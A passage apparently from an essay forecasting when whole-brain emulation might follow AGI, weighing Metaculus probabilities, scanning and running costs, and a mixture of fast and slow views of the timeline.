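The essay justifies such a low share by arguing that much of the time goes on raising money, training people and waiting for scarce machines, and that AI with enough resources could do many of these things in parallel. This is persuasive for imaging, but less so for testing whether a model learns properly, because each test can't start until the results of the last one are in.

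If AGI arrived in November 2030 and emulation followed within two years, the first emulation would run by late 2032. Metaculus users give AGI about a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036, so with a two-year delay, emulation would have about a 75% chance of arriving by late 2038. They give it only a 25% chance by early 2042. Even if AGI came in 2050, the same delay would make emulation possible in the early 2050s, two decades before their median forecast for emulation. Most Metaculus forecasters evidently expect a much longer delay, or doubt that anyone would build an emulation as soon as it was possible.

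The second doubt is reasonable, because scanning would kill a living volunteer, at least temporarily, and an emulation would cost far more to run than an equally capable AI. A government or company with superintelligent AI might have little reason to spend $10 billion on emulating a person. Others might want an emulation for medical research or in the hope of surviving death, and $10 billion could be a trivial sum in a rich post-AGI economy.

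Schons's view fits the 2070s much better. If AI helps with only some parts of the work, his range still applies, and 2073 is near the middle of it.

The Metaculus forecast could also be a mixture of the two views. Suppose the fast view implies a 70% chance of emulation before 2042 and 90% by 2073, while the slow view implies 5% before 2042. The fast view then needs a weight of about 31% to produce the actual forecast of 25% before 2042. For the combined median to stay at 2073, the slow view must imply about a 32% chance by that year. On these numbers, people with the fast view expect emulation decades before the 2070s, while people with the slow view expect it well after.
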